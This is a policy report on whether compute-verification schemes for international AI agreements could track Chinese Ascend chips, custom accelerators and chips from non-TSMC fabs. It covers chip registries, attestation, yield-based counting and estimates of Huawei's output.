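# Can hardware verification of AI agreements cover Chinese accelerators, custom chips and novel computing hardware?

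## What do current hardware verification designs assume about the chips?

Hardware verification of AI agreements means checking whether a state is keeping its promises about artificial intelligence by checking the computers it would need to break them. No such regime exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. Researchers have still worked out in some detail how the checks could run, mostly with data-centre chips designed by the American company Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC in mind. But Huawei sells a Chinese line called Ascend, Google designs chips for its own data centres, and some laboratories and start-ups are building processors that compute with light or with analog voltages. A check that works on an Nvidia chip may fail on these, depending on which properties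 of the hardware it relies on.

### What an AI chip is and how companies make one

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. Developers use these chips for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model runs. Familiar examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large training run needs thousands of these chips, joined into a cluster by links and switches called the interconnect.

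*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the three components that matter most. The logic die does the computing and is made in a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin silicon wiring layer; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that the fab makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging follows about eight weeks later. An inspector can therefore count the same chip in at least two places, at the fab and at packaging, before any customer receives it.

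### Why states would check the hardware

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data and algorithms are files that anyone with access can copy, and nobody can easily prove that no copy exists. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge compute easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. Ansari considers compute a good target because it is detectable (training needs a physical facility that draws a lot of power), excludable (governments can restrict who gets advanced chips) and quantifiable (the number of operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do).

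However, the same chips can train a prohibited model or run a permitted one, and the building looks the same in satellite images either way. Harack and colleagues conclude that remote observation cannot determine what a data centre computes, so the inspected state has to cooperate.

### What a verifier must establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND think tank, sets out what that cooperation would have to prove. It borrows two terms from computer security, calling the hardware owner who must show compliance the "prover" and the party who checks the owner's claims the "verifier". The paper covers large-scale use, meaning the work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. The prover first declares, in confidence, which large clusters it has and what it has used them for.

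A prover could then cheat in four ways. It could lie about a declared training run. It could describe the run truthfully and hope the verifier overlooks a breach, such as prohibited biological data in the training set. It could use a declared cluster for unreported work. Or it could keep a whole cluster secret. Each way of cheating corresponds to a subgoal, and the table lists the technical checks Baker and colleagues propose for each subgoal.

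| What the verifier must establish | Checks built into the chip | Checks outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: Declared work happened as declared | Signed certificates of what the chip ran | Network taps; repeating samples of the work |
| 1.B: Declared work complies with the rules | Evaluations on the prover's own chips | Evaluations on separate, trusted chips |
| 2.A: Declared clusters did no other large-scale work | Certificates that cover everything the chip ran | Network taps; power meters and other sensors |
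| 2.B: No large undeclared clusters exist | Tamper-proof chips locked against non-compliant work | Tracking chips from the fab; tamper-proof servers with the same lock |

If all four claims hold, no large violation can have taken place. But a prover who wants to cheat needs to beat only one check, and will pick the weakest. Suppose a verifier would catch nine false declarations in ten but only two hidden clusters in ten. Its chance of catching a determined cheat is then about 20%, and better checks on declared work would not raise it.

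Baker and colleagues guard against such weak points with six layers, each a set of similar methods that covers all four subgoals on its own. The layers are security features in the chip, taps on the network, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence. The last three depend on people rather than on the design of any chip. The technical layers could be more precise, but much of their equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

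*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem differently, by where the chips are. Chips already under monitoring must remain monitored, new chips must enter monitoring as they leave the factory, and undeclared existing chips must be found. The first requirement covers everything Baker and colleagues ask about declared clusters. The other two split their hidden-cluster subgoal, which matters because a verifier can count new chips at the factory but has to search for old ones. The division also gives an order of work, because once every new chip goes into a monitored site, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only one time, when the agreement starts. In the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, more effort had gone into watching monitored chips than into either of the other two problems.

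### Three families of technical checks

To track AI chips, inspectors record each new chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre, and later visit random samples to confirm that the chips are still there. This creates a chain of custody, a checked record of where a chip has been and who has held it, from the factory to its destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. For chips already in use, owners declare what they have and inspectors count the chips on site. Tracking requires little new technology, but it does require permission for foreign inspectors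 to enter factories and data centres, which may be harder to get.

Security features inside the chip could make the prover's own hardware produce the evidence. Of the three families of methods, only this one gives a direct view of the computation, while the other two rely on indirect evidence. The basic feature is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the chip also holds a secret key that its owner can neither read nor replace, that software can sign statements, called attestations, about the chip's identity and the code it runs. Baker and colleagues would extend attestation to certificates showing that a given model came from given code and data. They would keep the contents secret with confidential computing, which Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced in some form. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers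 around the world, because the delay limits how far away it can be.

Devices outside the chip would let a verifier check hardware it does not trust. Network taps would copy or fingerprint some of the data passing between chips, while sensors would log power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The evidence would go to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both parties physically secure. The verifier could also use this cluster to repeat random samples of the declared work, which is called re-execution. The sensor readings would help the verifier check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were busy. For example, a declared cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the declared work accounts for 20 million and the power readings show the chips busy throughout, the missing 1.6 million equal about 740 chips running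 in secret for the whole period. Such an estimate has a margin of error that can conceal small violations, so Baker and colleagues consider outside devices best suited to agreements that can tolerate some undeclared use.

### Five assumptions

These designs rest on five assumptions about the hardware, and different checks depend on each.

(1) *A few known companies design AI chips and sell them as identifiable products.* Chip registries and chains of custody depend on this. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that large American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the design work, and Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts one firm's share at about 86% of AI accelerators. Sales leave invoices, shipping papers and entries in company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could use evidence of this kind to match 15.7 million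 of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A registry also needs some way to tell chips apart, or a prover could show inspectors the same chips at two sites. A secret key in the hardware would make this possible. Where occasional visits are enough, Harack and colleagues mention the much cheaper method of covering the chip in adhesive glitter and photographing the pattern. The parties first have to agree which products count as AI chips. A footnote in the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work from MIRI, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, notes a growing market for chips specialised in inference, such as Groq's. These would probably train large models badly, but a determined state might use them for that anyway.

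(2) *One leading foundry and a few makers of memory and equipment supply all these designers.* A foundry runs fabs for other firms. Counting chips at the source is practical because there are so few places to count. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of advanced fabrication, and Akimitsu gives it about 90% of advanced packaging. The same figures show SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron holding the entire market for high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML as the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic output, most of which went into phones, personal computers and other products. Counting memory stacks or finished packages would therefore give inspectors a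 much better estimate of the number of AI chips than counting wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten's whole case for controlling new chips, including halting production as a last resort, depends on supply being this concentrated. Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the more ambitious chip features can be developed and deployed.

(3) *The chip has security features, and the verifier accepts its keys.* Every check built into the chip needs both. Published descriptions mostly start from Nvidia's H100, which has keys fused into it at manufacture, a secure boot process and signed attestation reports. Its security depends mostly on the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another device impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a well-equipped state. Even if the key is secure, the company that sells a chip normally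 decides which system software it will run, so a verifier who relies on the chip's signature also relies on that company and its factories. Baker and colleagues list untrusted designers and manufacturers among the hardest problems for on-chip checks, especially between the United States and China. They suggest that the verifier might approve the software instead of the seller.

(4) *The arithmetic is digital, so a verifier can count it and repeat it.* Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the standard method takes a billion multiplications on any digital chip. A verifier can therefore calculate how many operations a declared training run needed and compare the total with what the cluster could have done in the time. Re-execution also requires the arithmetic to be repeatable, because the verifier reruns a segment of the work and checks that the result matches, allowing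 for small numerical differences between runs. Re-execution, bookkeeping of chip use, and legal limits written as a number of operations all depend on this assumption.

(5) *Large clusters take up a lot of space and draw a lot of power.* The search for hidden clusters by satellite, aircraft or electricity records depends on this assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten measure clusters in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Satellite images reliably reveal such sites if nobody tries to disguise them, though this threshold comes from a single open study and intelligence agencies may do better. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling plant resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The method therefore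 assumes that each H100-equivalent draws roughly one kilowatt. If new hardware did the same work on a tenth of the power, the largest of these sites would draw only about one megawatt and would start to pass for an ordinary building.

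## How much AI computing power already lies outside the Nvidia and TSMC supply chain?

The assumptions that a few known companies sell AI chips and that TSMC makes nearly all of them can fail separately. Google designs its own TPUs, but TSMC makes them, so inspectors at TSMC could count them along with Nvidia's chips. Huawei's newest Ascend chips come from a Chinese fab, so inspectors at TSMC could not count them. At the end of 2025, Google's TPUs supplied about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, while chips neither designed by Nvidia nor made by TSMC supplied far less. Even in 2026, Huawei's output of such chips is only about 2% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

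### The world's stock of AI chips

AI chips differ so much in computing power that the number of chips is a poor measure of total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit performance instead. The unit reflects only theoretical peak speed. It leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software, all of which affect how much work a chip does in practice.

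Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips at the end of 2025. The unit is probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group. The other 3.36 million, three times as many, belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and an undeclared cluster could be hidden among them.

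The Chinese figure, just over 5% of the total, covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that companies in mainland China bought openly. It leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. Most of the smuggled chips pose a different problem from Ascend chips, because TSMC made them and inspectors there could have counted them before they disappeared.

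A newer count gives China a larger share. According to an October 2026 analysis of customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The newer count is based on the country where chips end up and the older one on who owns them, so the difference does not mean that China's share doubled within a year.

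### Custom chips that TSMC makes

Nearly 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are TPUs, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Broadcom, the American company that helps Google develop TPUs and ships them, delivered about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that these equal 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's figure and half of the TPU total Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

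Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium, the other large custom line, with support from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is least confident in its Trainium figures, which rest on indirect evidence and a few analysts, and most confident in its Nvidia figures, which rest on revenue that Nvidia reports. More companies are following. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and Meta's custom chips are moving into larger volumes, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

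The growth of custom chips makes hardware harder to track through sales records, since a company that builds chips for its own data centres does not sell them to a customer. These chips are still no harder to count at the factory, because they go through the same packaging lines as Nvidia's.

### Huawei's break with TSMC

Huawei's independence from TSMC is recent and incomplete. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C uses two. A large part of the Ascend stock in Chinese data centres may therefore contain dies from TSMC, the foundry that inspectors would watch.

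The next generation, the Ascend 950, uses dies from SMIC, China's leading foundry. Huawei sells it in two versions. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and suits the stage in which the model writes its answer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026: 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. At about half an H100 each, the 950s would add up to roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents made without TSMC, which is the 2% of Nvidia's output given above.

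Huawei has also brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960 chip. In September 2025 it promised the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks in China* (2025). On 17 September 2026, rotating chairman David Wang split the 960 into two versions, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of the old schedule and the 960PR one quarter ahead. The 970 is still due in 2028. Launch dates are weak evidence of volume, however, and the first chips of a generation may reach only a few customers.

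### How Ascend compares with Nvidia

Huawei's 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 to 1 in 2027. McGuire calculated almost the same figure from Huawei's and Nvidia's 2025 roadmaps, using total processing performance, the measure in US export controls. He also noted that the 950 scores lower on this measure than the 910C it replaces, possibly because SMIC has difficulty making powerful chips in quantity. The 950DT does much better in memory bandwidth, where it roughly matches the H100 and may match the B300 per dollar.

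Real performance is probably lower than the specified figures. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the roughly 80% expected from its specifications. Epoch AI attributes part of the shortfall to Huawei's software, which is less mature than Nvidia's.

The table shows how much chip counts and computing power can diverge. The last column is the ratio of the two, and all the figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

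| Maker | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | All of 2026 | 5.9 million | 23 million | 3.9 |
| Google (TPU) | July to September 2026 | 800,000 | 2 million | 2.5 |
| Huawei (Ascend) | All of 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 0.6 |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. A registry that tracks individual chips would therefore need more than six times as many entries for Huawei as for Nvidia to cover the same computing power. Google's TPU shipments in a single quarter were more than double Huawei's output for the year.

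Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips into one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. For the 960 generation, Cooter reports units of up to 4,096 chips that connect optically and combine into clusters of up to 512,000 chips. Epoch AI cautions that in Huawei's largest units, data passing between distant chips may cross several shared and congested links, while every chip in an Nvidia rack can reach every other at full speed.

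Such clusters also need more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Its 910B and 910C chips provide about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about twice the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use to judge what satellites can find. A site full of these chips should therefore be easier to spot than an H100 site with the same computing power.

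### Who sells AI chips in China

Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which relays a report in The Register, notes that Huawei relies on its own data and admits that Nvidia's Chinese market share is hard to measure. The claim is still plausible, because Epoch AI had already found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power, at least on paper, after Nvidia's official exports to the country paused. The United States later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, but the deliveries Nvidia reported made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, so Nvidia has been largely absent from the market Huawei leads.

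Xu also admitted that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand even in China, and so plans no broad expansion abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce.

Besides Huawei, Chinese makers include Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces, leaving about 20% for all the others. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. McGuire calculated that 300,000 of its best chips would equal about 12% of Huawei's 2025 output, using a high estimate of that output. Epoch AI expects the smaller makers to take a growing share of China's scarce memory supply, so a registry that covered only Huawei would miss more of China's production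 each year.

### How many chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's production in the same year differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Six months later, after the White House had approved exports of the H200, Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* relayed a Bloomberg report that US officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The table includes these and the other published figures, with the first three rows taken from McGuire.

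| Source of the estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce, June 2025 (all Chinese makers) | 200,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| US officials, as Tom's Hardware relayed | – | "a few million" |
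| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates differ partly because the sources count different things. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but expected a memory shortage to limit production to 300,000 finished chips at most. Epoch AI's higher figure accounts for memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before US controls took effect and memory they smuggled in afterwards. Policy may also have influenced the jump to a few million, which appeared in an account of why the White House had loosened its export controls. Huawei's strength was one of the reasons given.

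Huawei's statements make the lowest estimates hard to believe. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 clusters of 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each is a CloudMatrix 384, they hold at least 384,000 chips, nearly twice the Commerce Department's figure for all Chinese makers in 2025. The comparison is uncertain because Huawei did not give the clusters' size and may have built some of the chips in 2026.

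The difference between 200,000 and 800,000 chips in 2025 is about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or six data centres like the one at Horinger. If an agreement had used the lower figure as its baseline, China could have declared every chip the United States expected and still hidden three quarters of that year's production.

### Will the deficit last?

McGuire expects China to fall further behind. Even in his high case, Huawei's output drops from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A hundredfold increase in the number of chips would still leave it below half of Nvidia's total. His production forecasts turned out too low, since Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now 800,000 chips, which he had considered a very aggressive assumption. But his ratio for 2026 is still consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia because Nvidia's chips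 have improved so much.

Epoch AI considers memory the tightest limit on Huawei's output, which could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Both analyses predate the new dates for the Ascend 960. An earlier 960DT would help if Huawei doubles performance with each generation as planned, but the chip needs the same scarce memory.

Those who expect faster progress mostly look at whole systems. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, thinks that better packaging, optical networks and software are narrowing the effective gap. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China may not need to match Nvidia chip for chip if it can organise its weaker chips into large, well-run clusters. Epoch AI accepts that this could narrow the gap in practice, but finds too little evidence from real workloads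 to conclude that the gap closes. Better links between chips also do not increase the number of chips Huawei makes. A contributor to the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power, but only after 2030, when China might have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines and American data centres might run short of electricity.

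So the two sides disagree less than it seems about the years before 2030. For verification, the absolute amount of computing power matters more than the ratio to Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, all in factories outside TSMC's supply chain. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but more than half of the AI computing power the world had at the end of 2025.

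### Which models run on Chinese chips

Chinese developers use domestic chips much more for running models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times found in September 2026 that leading laboratories such as DeepSeek still trained largely on Nvidia hardware and used more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, in Inner Mongolia to run models.

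The main obstacle to using Chinese chips has been software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. But Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon said in 2026 that laboratories had become much less dependent on Nvidia's software over the previous 18 months. DeepSeek has since released tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier for other developers to use.

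Some large training runs have now moved to Chinese hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips, already common for inference, are beginning to power training runs. An agreement that monitored only Nvidia hardware would probably still catch most frontier training in China in 2026, but it would miss a run like Meituan's and much of the country's inference.

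## Can chips made in Chinese factories be counted, and hidden clusters found?

Inspectors could count chips from Chinese factories the same way as chips from TSMC if China let them in. Without that access, outsiders have to guess the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, and a wrong guess can leave hundreds of thousands of processors a year uncounted. Finding those processors once they are in a data centre is harder still, although Huawei's clusters draw so much power that satellites have a somewhat better chance of spotting them.

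### How inspectors would count chips

To count chips, inspectors at the fab first record how many blank wafers enter production each month and for which design, because the same line can make phone processors one week and AI chips the next. Weeks later, the finished wafers go through electrical tests that separate working dies from defective ones. Inspectors need to watch these tests, or repeat them on a random sample of rejected dies, because the fab could otherwise declare working dies as scrap and use them later.

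Inspectors can check the processors leaving the packaging plant against the dies that arrived. If 200,000 good dies arrive and 90,000 two-die processors leave, the plant must account for the other 20,000 dies, either as scrap that inspectors can examine or as stock still at the plant. Memory stacks provide a separate check, because every processor of a given model uses the same number of them.

Each processor then gets a serial number, ideally one that is hard to copy, and a registry records which data centre it goes to. Inspectors check the number again when the processor is installed, and Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras to make sure declared chips stay in the building. Baker and colleagues would check only a random sample of chips and might exempt people who use small quantities.

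A fairly small sample is enough to detect missing processors. If a registry lists 100,000 processors and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who ask to see 300 processors, picked at random by serial number, have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 100 are missing, they need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The calculation is the same for an Ascend as for an Nvidia chip. But only the factory count can reveal processors that never received a serial number, because they are not on the list that inspectors sample from.

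### How much an unknown yield could hide

The following example is illustrative and does not describe a real factory. A fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each wafer has room for 80 dies, and each processor uses two. Its monthly output is:

processors = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

Eighty dies per wafer is realistic for Huawei. The Ascend 910B die measures 665 square millimetres, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing the wafer area by the die area gives 106 dies, and the usual correction for dies that would overlap the wafer's edge leaves about 80. The last column of the table assumes that each processor needs eight memory stacks.

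| Yield | Working dies a month | Processors a month | Memory stacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240,000 | 120,000 | 960,000 |
| 40% | 320,000 | 160,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 50% | 400,000 | 200,000 | 1,600,000 |

If the fab declares a yield of 30% and the true figure is 50%, inspectors who count every wafer correctly will still miss 80,000 processors a month, or 960,000 a year. On paper, a two-die Ascend 910C has about 0.8 times the performance of an H100, so a year of such cheating would hide roughly 770,000 H100-equivalents. Even an accurate declaration could become far too low within a year, because yields usually rise as engineers gain experience with a process.

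Counting memory stacks would narrow the gap. If inspectors find that packaging plants received 1,040,000 stacks in a month, the plants can have made at most 130,000 processors. That cuts the largest possible surplus over the declared 120,000 from 80,000 to 10,000. Counting finished packages would give the total directly, whatever the yield. But a fab that declared a 30% yield and achieved 50% would still have 160,000 spare dies each month, which a secret packaging plant could use once it had enough memory. Inspectors would therefore need to track the spare dies too.

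Stockpiled memory weakens the memory check. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Huawei had stored enough high-bandwidth memory for more than a year of production. China would have to declare what remains, and inspectors could confirm only the part they were shown. Processors that use other types of memory would avoid this check.

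### Which steps would work in China

None of these steps requires the factory to belong to TSMC. China's supply chain also has few places to inspect, at least for its best chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as the country's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process, the generation Nvidia last used for its A100 in 2020. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for that capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Inspectors on SMIC's advanced lines could therefore count dies for Huawei and many of its domestic rivals.

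But they would have to check what is on each wafer, because SMIC also makes phone processors on its advanced lines, including Huawei's Kirin 9030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that this chip uses N+3, SMIC's latest 7-nanometre-class process. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend AI dies a year if it gave them all the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecasts. SMIC gives them only a share of that capacity, and outsiders do not know how much. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so its total number of wafers is much easier to estimate than the number that carry AI dies.

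Inspectors cannot tell what kind of chips a SMIC fab could make by looking for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, because SMIC has none. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests this check because EUV machines make it easy to tell what kind of chips a fab could produce. SMIC prints its finest circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which also print chips for cars and televisions. The paper also suggests estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That would still work in China, but it would give only the maximum for all chips combined.

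Chinese memory is at an earlier stage. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading maker, began producing small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, in August 2026. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports that CXMT plans to go ahead even though only 20% to 30% of the output is usable. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) forecasts mass production at the end of 2026. It puts the yield at about 30% for making the memory dies and about 70% for stacking them eight layers high, which gives a combined yield of about 21%.

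The yield problem occurs in memory too. If CXMT raised its yield from 21% to 42%, the same number of wafers would produce twice as many stacks, and inspectors who counted only memory wafers would not notice. They would have to count finished stacks. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's chief executive mentioned three wafer fabs at an earnings briefing. Inspectors would therefore have few sites to visit, although these fabs also make ordinary memory.

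Packaging is the least documented stage. Huawei cannot use TSMC's packaging lines, so Chinese plants have presumably assembled its recent Ascend processors, but little public information exists about how many plants do this work or how much they waste. An agreement would need a complete list of these plants, because the packaging count would miss chips from any plant left off it.

### Will China get its own lithography machines?

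China's chip production will probably stay concentrated while the country depends on imported lithography machines. Its own toolmakers are now strong in etching and in depositing thin films but weak in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares a Chinese target of five immersion DUV machines a year with 130 from ASML. (Immersion machines, the most precise DUV type, shine light through a film of water.) *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the first five Chinese machines have gone to a fab for testing. They belong to a programme for 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind the process that SMIC uses for Ascend.

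China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it has not yet made any chips. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while commercial machines use several hundred watts. The company says 90% of the light source's parts are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the device three to five years from mass production and names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

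A light source is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history to suggest starting points for forecasting when China will make its own machines at commercial scale. These are the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. They accept that state support and copying ASML's approach could bring these dates forward. Even if the dates are several years too late, China would still rely on ASML's machines for the rest of this decade, and ASML knows how many it has sold there.

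### Counting with and without Chinese consent

Replacing TSMC with SMIC mostly changes who has to agree to inspections. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, so a verifier would not need Beijing's permission to count chips there on their way to China. Inspectors would need that permission to enter SMIC, CXMT and the Chinese packaging plants. The table compares what inspectors could do on site with the evidence available from outside.

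| Step | With inspectors on site | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Count wafers for each design | Estimate total capacity from machines, floor area and company reports |
| Yield | Watch tests and retest rejected dies | Infer it from chip size, leaks and other fabs |
| Memory | Count finished stacks | Trace imports and estimate Chinese output |
| Packaging | Count processors and examine scrap | Compare product launches and sales claims |
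| Installation | Check serial numbers against the registry | Use satellite images, power data and informants |

Even the outside methods work less well for Chinese chips. Wasil and colleagues propose checking customs records for unusual imports of AI hardware, but they note that a state could evade this by making chips domestically or using older ones. Huawei makes chips in China and also uses older ones.

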